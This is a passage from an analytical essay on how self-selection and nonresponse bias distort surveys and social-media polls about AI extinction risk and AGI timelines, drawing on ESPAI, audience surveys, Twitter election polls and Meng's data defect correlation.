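This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the field, because the correction removes people who may have been too keen to reply but does not add anyone who refused. A researcher who thought hard about AI risk, decided it was nonsense and deleted the e-mail is missing from both the original and corrected results. It would not take a huge number of such people to change a result. On the separate question about the long-run impact of HLMI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people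 with that view were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would not be a majority of those invited.

How much respondents had thought also matters more for high estimates than for the median. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought little. If the more thoughtful group was over-represented, the share giving at least 10% is probably somewhat inflated, even though the overall median is not. One table in the paper shows a far larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But another table, apparently using the same groups, gives the first group a median of 5% for that outcome. Both can't be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be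 above 10%, so the gap between 9% and 5% is safer to quote.

Nor does it show that thinking about AI makes people worried. Some will have thought about it because they were worried already.

### The charge of alarmism

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), several researchers raised broader objections to the survey's funding, questions and participants. Grace answered some of these objections in the article and more in October 2025, when AI Impacts published its account of the methodology.

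AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Some researchers suspected that this funding had influenced the questions. Grace replied in 2025 that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. She added that the team had paid respondents about $100,000, which would make little sense if it wanted a biased sample.

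I find no fault with that as an answer to the charge of rigging.

The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so a sceptic can check the results. But a project founded on concern about advanced AI will naturally ask about extinction out of sincere interest, even with no pressure from a funder. The funding is therefore a better reason to examine the choice of questions than to doubt the calculations.

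Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected to the questions. He said many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

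Dietterich is right that an answer that assumes HLMI is not a forecast of what will happen, and journalists who leave out the assumption misreport the answer. But the three extinction questions don't ask respondents to assume HLMI, and anyone who thought the idea of extinction absurd could enter zero. If most had, there would have been no alarming headline. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

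Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. Grace defended the survey in 2024 by saying it is important to know whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously. That is true, but a question that doesn't specify a mechanism can't show what they are taking seriously. AI Impacts partly concedes this, saying that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" could mislead if many had such outcomes in mind.

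Dietterich read the questions and then declined to answer, and this kind of non-response would bias the results. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Even if all of them had answered and put the risk from loss of control below 10%, the share of respondents putting it at 10% or higher would have fallen only from 51% to 43%. Many of them probably left for reasons other than the extinction questions, since extinction first came up on the third page.

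People can also refuse on principle without opening the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded, and two of the twelve who did mentioned consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people are far too few for an estimate. AI Impacts considers it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, and says the effect would be small even then. If that many did, all of them would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 51% would fall only to 47%.

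Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply to her survey invitation because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who e-mail her. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people who get less e-mail. The citation figures show she was right about who replies, but seniority makes little difference to the answers. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

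Mitchell also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Payments and reminders cannot fix this gap, because people who published only at those conferences were never invited to respond. They might well give more weight to present harms and less to extinction. "Authors at six AI venues" therefore describes the people surveyed more accurately than "AI researchers" does.

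### Comparing response rates

Critics of ESPAI can point to the UCL survey, in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give the rate as 7.6%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The UCL team used an online archive to find 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers, and invited a random selection of 99,516 to take its survey. Of those invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team analysed 4,260 of the completed surveys, or about 4% of the number invited. In ESPAI, 18% opened the survey, which is comparable to the UCL team's 7.6%, and 15% answered it, which is comparable to the 4%. ESPAI also paid people and sent more reminders, while the UCL team offered no payment and sent two reminders.

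A higher response rate helps less than this contrast suggests. If q is the share of non-respondents who hold an opinion, the error in the published figure is

(1 − r) × (p − q)

If respondents and non-respondents differ by ten percentage points, the error is 8.5 points with a response rate of 15% and 9.6 points with 4%. At response rates this low, the error depends mostly on the difference in opinion, so the vague invitation and the comparison with non-respondents count more in ESPAI's favour than the response rate does. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that their own survey has some self-selection bias, but they do not estimate its size.

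The response rate for ESPAI may have fallen since then. AI Impacts reports 1,580 respondents for the 2024 edition, and its description of the methodology implies that tens of thousands of people received invitations. If at least 20,000 did, no more than 8% replied.

### How the choice of population changes the answer

All of these calculations concern authors of AI papers. A survey of a different group can give a very different result even if everyone replies.

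The clearest example is a February 2026 survey of people attending a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, run by the meeting's organisers. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, more cheaply and better than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the ESPAI median for the next 100 years.

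Nobody in this group gave a year later than 2045 for a 50% chance of AGI. A writer could therefore accurately report that 100% of the AI safety leaders surveyed thought AGI had at least a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years.

The easier target and more than two years of progress between the surveys explain some of the difference from ESPAI's 2047. But only two months later, LEAP's experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, and their definition excludes all physical work. The choice of respondents probably explains most of that gap. Researchers tend to enter AI safety because they already think powerful AI is coming soon and could be disastrous, so a survey of the field's leaders partly measures the beliefs that led them to join. The organisers warned that the group was likely to be skewed this way.

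Even these respondents did not all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. The same respondent added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Other groups of experts sound much calmer, although they answered different questions.

| Population | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047 |
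| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | Median year for an even chance of AGI is 2033 |
| Members of AAAI | 475 | 76% think that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI |
| Computer science professors, 2023 | 216 | 72% are optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17% are pessimistic |

The professors' optimism is close to that of the ESPAI respondents, 68% of whom thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. This optimism is weak evidence of how much danger they see, because a professor can be optimistic overall and still see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Mixed feelings seem common. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

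Staff at frontier laboratories may also differ from academics. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, all the researchers at frontier companies had engaged with the idea of AI automating its own development, and they said they regularly discussed it at work. Academics had often given it little thought and were more likely to see major obstacles. To explain the difference, some laboratory researchers said they had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, while an academic said that colleagues who raise the subject risk being taken for cranks. Interviewees also mentioned that researchers who believe in the idea leave universities for the laboratories, and that companies want to impress investors.

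This contrast is only suggestive because it rests on 25 interviews. Ten participants came through personal contacts and referrals, and the team found others by searching for papers on topics such as the "intelligence explosion", so even the academics were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

The larger surveys do not show a simple split between companies and universities. In ESPAI, the two groups gave the same median risk of extinction, and in the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. However, "industry" in those surveys covers any company, so the staff of five frontier laboratories could hold quite unusual views without affecting the median.

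### Engineers and executives

Most people who work in technology do not publish research, so the surveys of researchers and other experts cannot show what software engineers or technology executives expect.

The Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys reach engineers, but respondents choose whether to take part, so the answers to even a perfectly worded question about dangerous autonomy might not represent engineers as a whole. Anthropic's staff survey covers one company and concerns capability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 McKinsey survey of corporate leaders as related work, but corporate leaders in general are a different group from the people who run technology companies.

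The best-known surveys on this question don't cover most of "the tech community", and good data on researchers can't fill the gap. Suppose publishing researchers make up one in twenty of the people a writer means by that phrase, and we know for certain that 51% of those researchers hold some opinion. By the same worst-case arithmetic as before, the share of the whole community that holds it could be anything from about 3% to 98%.

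## How social-media polls select their voters

Nobody has a list of the whole tech community, so people who want its opinion often turn to a poll on a social network. X, formerly Twitter, lets any user attach one to a post. People vote only if they come across the poll and care enough to answer, and their opinions about AI can affect both.

### From followers to votes

A poll first reaches its author's followers. People mostly follow accounts that interest them, and many prefer accounts they agree with. Someone who posts daily about the dangers of AI will therefore attract a more worried following than someone who mocks those worries.

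Election polls give a rough idea of how much a poll's author affects its result. In *Election Polls on Social Media*, Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024) used software to estimate the politics of people who wrote, liked or reposted Twitter polls about the 2020 US presidential election. Among 595 polls with at least 60 votes, Donald Trump's share was 12 percentage points higher in polls by Republican-leaning authors than in polls by moderates, after adjusting for other measured traits. The author's full influence may be larger, because those traits include the politics of the people who liked and reposted the poll, and the author's own politics help to determine who those people are.

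X's ranking system then decides which users see the poll. In an audit of the site's default feed, "For You", *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that only 20% of the posts came from accounts the user followed. A poll can therefore reach plenty of strangers, but they are not a random selection. According to the ranking code that X (2026) has published, a model uses each person's past activity to predict the probability of 15 possible reactions to a post, including liking it, replying to it and blocking its author. The post's score for that person is

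score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. A person who often replies to posts about AI risk is therefore more likely to see a poll about it than a colleague who scrolls past them. This includes people who reply to scoff, so the system probably shows the poll more often to people with strong opinions on either side than to people who are indifferent. Voting in a poll isn't one of the 15 reactions.

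Emotional posts seem to do well under this kind of ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a study that collected the same Twitter users' ranked and chronological feeds at the same time. The ranked feed contained more posts that were emotional or disparaged opposing groups, though users didn't necessarily prefer them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post on X by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the frontier laboratories of gambling with people's lives, drew over 110 million views. A poll on AI risk posted that week would probably have reached a larger and more worried audience than the same poll a month earlier.

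X's algorithm also changes. In January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to republish the code every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Two identical polls posted months apart may therefore reach people selected in different ways, so their results could differ even if nobody has changed their mind.

Most people who see a poll don't vote in it. Voting takes one tap, so the usual reason is probably lack of interest, and voters are therefore likely to be more interested in the subject than viewers as a whole. Some people invited to take ESPAI also choose not to answer, but AI Impacts could at least compare those who replied with those who didn't. X hides voters' identities even from the poll's author, so pollsters there can't make that comparison.

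Some voters repost the poll to their own followers, who tend to share their views. By then they have seen the running totals, so supporters of the losing answer can ask their followers to vote, and supporters of the winning one can show off their lead. Scarano and colleagues couldn't identify voters either, but they found that people who reposted or liked the election polls leaned even further to the right than the people who had posted them.

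Modest differences at each stage can compound. Suppose that 20% of a million tech workers expect dangerous autonomy within twenty years, and that this group is 1.5 times as likely as the others to follow a certain author, to see her poll if they follow her, and to vote if they see it.

| Imaginary tech workers | Expect it | Don't expect it | Share who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200,000 | 800,000 | 20% |
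| Follow the author (3% and 2%) | 6,000 | 16,000 | 27% |
| See the poll (30% and 20%) | 1,800 | 3,200 | 36% |
| Vote (15% and 10%) | 270 | 320 | 46% |

The author would report that 46% of tech workers expect dangerous autonomy. If she were a well-known sceptic and all three ratios were reversed, she would report 7% from the same million people.

### Bots and bought votes

Some votes in social-media polls are bought. Scarano and colleagues posted test polls on Twitter, bought 100 votes for each from online stores, and cast one genuine vote for the opposite answer. In the nine trials they report, the public totals were between 120 and 138, because the stores delivered more votes than the team had paid for. The private statistics that Twitter showed to the poll's creator recorded one vote each time. Twitter's software apparently excluded the fake votes from the private count but included them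 in the public one.

The team then asked 984 people who had posted real election polls for their private counts, but only 22 replied. Their polls had 3,605 public votes and 1,555 private ones, so 57% of the public votes were questionable. A test poll answered only by the researchers' colleagues had a gap of 40%, so questionable votes are not necessarily fake. Polls from before election day had a larger share of questionable votes than polls from after it, as one would expect if somebody had been trying to influence the polls. Accounts that liked or reposted election polls also looked more like bots than accounts that did the same for other polls of similar size.

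All this concerns a presidential election, where people had strong reasons to cheat. A poll about AI may attract fewer bought votes. But sharing the link in a large group chat of people who are worried or scornful about AI could distort the poll just as badly, even if each person voted only once.

### What fits into four options

X's poll format limits even a careful author. According to X's current help page, a poll can have at most four options of up to 25 characters each. The phrase "dangerously autonomous AI" uses all 25, leaving no room for a date or a probability. The question can be as long as a post, so it could include a short definition, but there is no separate place for instructions. A poll runs for between five minutes and seven days, with one day as the default, which favours people who open X every day.

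According to the help page, a user can vote once. The page describes no check on the user's profession or country, or on whether the same person has voted from a second account. Someone who wants only software engineers to answer a poll can only ask others not to vote.

X shows people a poll's results once they vote, so someone who is only curious has a reason to pick an answer at random. To prevent this, many poll creators make one of the four options "see results". That leaves three for opinions, which is enough for "under 10%", "10–50%" and "over 50%" but not for a finer scale.

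Polls with room for more options can still offer poor ones. Readers of the technology news site Slashdot voted on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, with choices that went up to "within 1,000 years" and "never". Several readers pointed out that anyone who expects it within 50 years also expects it within 1,000, and at least one chose the longest period for that reason. The count for 50 years therefore missed some of the people who expected AGI by then.

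A six-option poll on a forum run by the research firm Gartner had a similar problem. In *Is it alarmist to consider AI-induced human extinction a global priority*, 48% of voters chose "No, it is not alarmist" and another 10% chose the option that AI extinction should have a higher priority. The second group presumably doesn't find the idea alarmist either, so a writer could report 48% or 58%. The poll displays its number of views, which quoted results from X polls often omit. It had 126 voters and 921 views, or about one vote for every seven views. The share of viewers who voted was higher if some viewed the poll more than once.

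### A twenty-year poll about AI

One Twitter poll did use a twenty-year period, but it was about people's reaction to AI rather than AI itself. A user with about 124,000 followers asked how likely a strong, organised backlash against AI was within the next 20 years. Of the 1,203 voters, 1,106 chose an option that gave a likelihood, and about 69% of those put the chance above 20%.

He warned readers not to treat the results as representative. Only about 1% of his followers had voted, which he called typical. As far as he could tell, they were mostly American, male and college-educated, with politics ranging from conservative and libertarian to slightly left of centre. He also described them as "somewhat ornery", which might well affect how likely they think a backlash is.

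People who repeat the 69% figure can misstate it in several ways. It is a share of only the voters who gave a likelihood. The same people make up about 63% of all 1,203 voters and, assuming that every voter followed him, roughly 0.6% of his followers. An answer of 25% was enough to be counted in the 69%, so the figure does not show that 69% expected a backlash.

Despite the warning, one reader in the discussion beneath his write-up took the surprising result as a sign that effective altruists had been underestimating the chance of a backlash. That may be true, but 1,203 votes from one man's audience are very weak evidence for it. Another reader asked what an anti-AI backlash would look like, which voters had to guess for themselves.

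The hobby site Geek Native asked its readers *Do you think AI will endanger humanity in your lifetime?*, which is closer to the danger in the claim but has a vaguer deadline. Just over 41% answered yes, and the published percentages fit a total of 162 answers. "In your lifetime" might mean seventy years to a teenager and fifteen to a pensioner, and the site admits that it defined neither "AI" nor "endanger". Everyone who answered was entered in a draw for a novel based on the video game *Halo*. A prize can make a poll less skewed by attracting people who don't care about the question, but this one also attracted science fiction fans, and the site had taken the question from the game's themes.

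Splitting a complicated question into several polls doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One blogger described a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet and posted Twitter polls about ten steps in its plan to kill everyone, then one about the whole plan. He told voters to assume at each step that the earlier ones had succeeded. About a third still thought humans would survive an AI that already controlled the world, had automated its infrastructure and wanted humans dead. In the final poll, 34.1% thought the AI would probably succeed and 49.1% thought it wouldn't. Multiplying the answers for the separate steps would have given the AI much lower odds. The blogger concluded that many voters had not accepted the assumptions, and that such polls can't measure conditional probabilities.

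### Verified tech workers

A poll can be unreliable even if only real tech workers can vote. In 2017, the anonymous workplace app Blind asked users whether they supported Musk, who had called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called such talk irresponsible. The poll ran in a channel open only to users whose employment at one of the top 100 US tech companies Blind had verified.

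More than 700 people answered, according to Blind's article on HackerNoon. They preferred Musk by 52% to 48%, but the AI experts among them preferred Zuckerberg by 60% to 40%. The article doesn't give the number of experts or explain how Blind identified them.

Verification confirmed that the voters worked in technology, but they had still chosen to join Blind, read that channel and vote, and nobody knows how their colleagues would have answered. Most of the AI experts who voted disagreed with the majority of the whole group, so if more of the AI experts on Blind had seen the question, "tech workers" might have sided with Zuckerberg.

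Voters were choosing between two celebrities, Musk and Zuckerberg. A voter could support Musk because she wanted regulation, expected a catastrophe or disliked Facebook. Some Zuckerberg supporters explained their votes by how limited AI was at the time, which is little evidence of what they expected twenty years later. One IBM employee wrote that AI "in its current form" was not intelligent at all.

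### An audience that came to hear about extinction

No one seems to have put the same question about dangerous AI to a random sample of tech workers and to the voters in a social-media poll. The closest measured comparison is between the 2023 ESPAI and the audience of a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the talk and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

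Before Soares spoke, the median answer for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. The median among AI researchers had been 5%. Some of this gap is probably self-selection, since people who come to hear about a book with that title resemble the followers of an account that posts about AI risk, but the two surveys also differed in other ways.

| | Harvard audience | ESPAI respondents |
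|---|---|---|
| Who they were | Mostly people working outside academia or retired | Authors at six AI venues |
| How they came to answer | Attended the event and opened a link or QR code | Received an e-mail invitation |
| Date | March 2026 | October 2023 |
| Assumption in the question | AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | None |
| Form of answer | One of seven ranges | Any number |
| Answers analysed | 89 | 1,321 |

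Most of these differences could have raised the audience's estimates. Assuming that nobody restrains the companies rules out some of the ways a disaster might be avoided. AI had improved greatly in the two and a half years between the surveys. The middle of the seven ranges, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have appealed to people who had no idea. The Harvard respondents also selected themselves twice, first by attending and then by completing both surveys, which only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees did.

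Another question allows a cleaner comparison, because three groups responded to exactly the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The wording can't explain those gaps. Time might explain some of them, but it would have to explain a difference of more than 50 points between two groups at the same university, only two years apart. It is more likely that the audience was unusual from the start. (Few of its members were undergraduates, so age could also play a part.)

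Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much audience members had heard about AI risk and how high they estimated it to be before the talk. Newcomers gave much the same estimates as self-described experts. Whatever drew these people to the event was apparently associated with high estimates even among those who knew little about the arguments, so a pollster couldn't remove the bias just by excluding the enthusiasts.

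The talk then raised the median to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Alarming posts may have a similar effect on people who vote in a poll in the same thread, because they read the argument just before they answer.

### Comparing Twitter polls with election results

Researchers can check election polls against the results, which they can't yet do for polls about AI in the 2040s. Scarano and colleagues estimated from a random tenth of all tweets that users posted about 130,000 polls about the two main candidates in 2020. They then examined 1,440 polls, found through a separate search, that asked people how they would vote or who they thought would win.

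| 2020 presidential election | Support for Trump |
|---|---|
| Twitter polls, average | 58% |
| Mainstream polls, average | 42% |
| Actual vote | 46.8% |

The Twitter polls wrongly showed Trump winning. The mainstream polls understated his share, partly because they usually include undecided voters and minor candidates. Trump won 47.7% of the votes cast for either him or Joe Biden, so the average Twitter poll overstated his share by about ten points.

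Single polls were much less reliable than the average. The Twitter results had a variance of 750, compared with 10 for the mainstream polls, or standard deviations of about 27 and 3 percentage points. A single Twitter poll could easily have been 30 points off, and people who quote a poll about AI usually have only one.

The direction of the error would also have been hard to guess in advance. The people who wrote, liked and shared election polls on Twitter leaned to the right, although the makeup of social media users suggested that the polls would favour Biden. Scarano and colleagues cite a survey in which 36% of social media users identified as Democrats, compared with 30% of the US population. Knowing that X has many users who work in technology or are excited about AI therefore doesn't tell us which way its polls on AI lean.

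Support for Trump in the Twitter polls fell sharply just after election day. Few Americans can have changed their preference that quickly. Scarano and colleagues suggest that his supporters may have lost interest in online polls after the election, that organised manipulation may have stopped, or that voters may have been reacting to the results as they came in. Either of the first two explanations would mean that the poll results changed because different accounts were voting.

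Four years later the error was larger. Grabowicz reports in *Can election results be predicted by correcting biases in social polls* that polls on X gave Trump an average of 70% to 75% against Kamala Harris in 2024, before his team corrected for who had taken part. In the count two days after the election, Trump had 51.7% of the votes cast for the two candidates. One of these polls, run by Musk, drew more than 5 million votes and put Trump at 73.2%, over 21 points too high.

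## Calculating the error of a self-selected poll

By the usual formula, Musk's poll on the 2024 election had a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points, a tiny fraction of its actual error. The formula covers only the error that comes from choosing people at random, but the respondents to Musk's poll selected themselves.

### What the usual margin of error measures

A pollster who draws names from a list by chance will get different people each time, and so a slightly different percentage. The margin of error describes this variation. When opinion is evenly split, it is

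1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of answers. About 95% of random samples give a result within this distance of the truth. With 1,000 answers the margin is 3.1 percentage points, and with 5,000 it is 1.4.

The calculation works only if the pollster knows each person's chance of selection and that chance doesn't depend on the person's opinion. The polling company Gallup warns that the first condition fails for opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys online. In a social-media poll the second usually fails too, because people's views on AI can affect whether they follow the author, see the poll and vote. More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct the bias that arises when one side is more likely to vote.

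### An exact formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error of any sample, random or not. The formula uses two numbers for each person in the population. G is 1 if the person holds the opinion and 0 if not, and R is 1 if the person voted in the poll and 0 if not.

1. The true share is the average of G over everyone. The poll's result is the average of G among voters only, which equals the average of R × G over everyone, divided by the average of R. The average of R is f, the share of the population that voted.
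2. Subtracting the true share from the poll's result gives: error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f.
3. The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance always equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.
4. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f).

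The result is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is 0.5 when the population is evenly split and 0 when everyone agrees. The middle term depends only on the fraction of the population that voted, and is zero if everyone votes. The last term, ρ (rho), which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between holding the opinion and voting in the poll.

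A population of ten is small enough to check by hand. Five people hold the opinion, and four people vote, including three of those five. The poll result is 75%, but the true share is 50%. The average of R × G is 0.3 and f is 0.4, so the error is (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.25. The correlation is about 0.41, and 0.41 × √(0.6/0.4) × 0.5 is also about 0.25.

The formula holds however people came to vote, because it is only a rearrangement of the error. But the recorded votes must be real opinions, as Meng points out. Bought votes and misread questions add separate errors.

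### 5,000 votes for a million tech workers

Suppose that 5,000 of a million tech workers vote in a poll, that half of the million hold the opinion, and that the data defect correlation is 0.02. Then f is 0.005, and

error = 0.02 × √(0.995/0.005) × 0.5 = 0.02 × 14.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

The poll shows 64% instead of 50%. Its error is 14 percentage points, ten times the 1.4 points of the usual margin.

A correlation of 0.02 matters in a poll this small relative to the population, because the largest possible correlation is only 0.07, reached when every voter holds the opinion. In this example, 0.02 means that people who hold the opinion are 1.8 times as likely to vote as people who don't, which is not an extreme difference. For the imaginary author whose followers, viewers and voters each leaned one way by a factor of 1.5, a correlation of 0.016 made the result 26 points too high.

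The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected error. For a small share of a large population it is very nearly

f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

which here is (1/199) × 2,500, or about 13. The 5,000 votes are worth as much as the answers of 13 randomly chosen tech workers.

Ten times as many votes may or may not help.

| | 5,000 votes | 50,000 votes, same correlation | 50,000 votes, same 1.8 ratio |
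|---|---|---|---|
| Usual margin of error | 1.4 points | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Actual error | 14.1 points | 4.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Effective sample size | 13 | 132 | 13 |

If the correlation stays at 0.02, the error falls to 4.4 points, which is still ten times the margin of error. For the correlation to stay there, the 45,000 new voters must split almost evenly, 53% to 47%, although the first 5,000 did not. If the poll instead reaches more of the same sorts of people, those who hold the opinion remain 1.8 times as likely to vote as those who don't. The correlation then rises to about 0.065 and the error doesn't shrink at all, but the larger vote makes the result look more convincing, as Meng warns.

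The error of a self-selected poll also depends on the size of the population, which hardly affects the error of a random sample. In a random sample from a million people, the correlation ρ is typically about 0.001, and it gets smaller as the population grows, but it doesn't have to shrink when people choose whether to take part. The poll's error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is √(N − 1) × ρ, where N is the population size. For a million people and a correlation of 0.02, that is 20 standard errors, however many people vote.

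Election surveys show the effect at much smaller correlations. Using a large survey from 2016, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were slightly less likely to be in the data. At that correlation, combined polls covering 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Their margin of error would be about 5 points, instead of the 0.06 points for a random sample of the same size. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same method to the 2024 election. The errors in estimates of Trump's support exceeded ten standard errors in states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the normal range in Vermont and Wyoming.

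### Why the poll cannot reveal its own error

We can't calculate the correlation between voting and opinion from the poll alone, because everyone in it voted (R = 1) and the calculation also requires data on people who didn't. An author who sees 64% among 5,000 votes therefore can't tell which row of this table describes her poll.

| Data defect correlation | True share among a million tech workers |
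|---|---|
| −0.02 | 76% |
| −0.01 | 70% |
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 57% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 43% |

The votes alone don't show how strongly people's opinions correlate with whether they respond, so a pollster can't use them to calculate the error and subtract it. Election pollsters can calculate this correlation once officials have counted the ballots, and Meng suggests using past values as a guide to the next election. No such count exists for what tech workers think about AI. A proper random survey of them would supply one, but it would also make the poll unnecessary.

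Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters report a total margin of error, based on the largest possible error once non-response and other faults are included. For a result of 64% among 5,000 votes, with nothing known about the other 995,000 people, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.8%, so the total margin would be about 64 points. This is the same worst-case calculation as for ESPAI, and anyone who prefers a narrower range has to state their assumptions about the people who didn't vote.

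### Two large polls that failed

The magazine Literary Digest had run large opt-in polls on presidential elections since at least 1916 and published the raw percentages as forecasts, according to *Non-Representative Surveys*. In 1936 more than two million people returned its questionnaire, and the magazine predicted a landslide for the Republican, Alf Landon, over President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont, with 60.8% of the vote to Landon's 36.5%. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues explain in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* that the respondents were mostly car owners, telephone owners and the magazine's own subscribers, groups that included too few of Roosevelt's supporters.

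The Digest had Landon ahead, so Roosevelt's share of the replies for the two men was below 50%. His actual share of their combined vote was 62.5%, so the error was more than 12 points. The effective sample size also equals σ² divided by the square of the error, which gives at most 15, so the two million replies were no more accurate than a random sample of 15 voters would typically be. George Gallup used a far smaller but more representative sample. His final poll gave Roosevelt 53.8%, seven points too low, but had the right winner.

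In the second case, *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Answers | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
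| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

At the end of May, the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70%, while the official figure was 53% (Harvard University, *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, 2021). Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April had an effective sample size below 10. The smallest survey, by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. The official figure fell within its stated margin of error in 10 of 11 waves.

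In the two big surveys, Facebook invited users at random and the Census Bureau wrote to a random selection of the households for which it had a phone number or e-mail address, so people selected themselves mainly by choosing whether to reply. A poll on X doesn't even invite people at random, so there is no reason to expect a smaller correlation from it.

Vaccination surveys in India and Germany had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India, a volunteer survey with typically 25,000 answers and a designed survey with 2,700. The volunteer survey overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, and the designed survey by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys missed the vaccination rate by more than their stated margin of error.

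*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the American study, objects that the data defect correlation leaves out errors other than biased sampling and can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Both objections are fair. A survey that is always 17 points too high would still measure a rise correctly. But the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise as well as the level.

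### What weighting can repair

Weighting gives more influence to answers from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Suppose that researchers are 10% of tech workers and engineers are the rest, but researchers cast half of the votes in a poll. If 60% of the researchers and 20% of the engineers say yes, the raw result is 40%. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%. The weighted result is correct only if, in each group, the people who didn't vote would have answered like those who did.

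In the last 45 days before the 2012 presidential election, Wang and colleagues ran a daily opt-in poll on Microsoft's Xbox, and 345,858 people took part. Men made up 93% of the participants but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the participants but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

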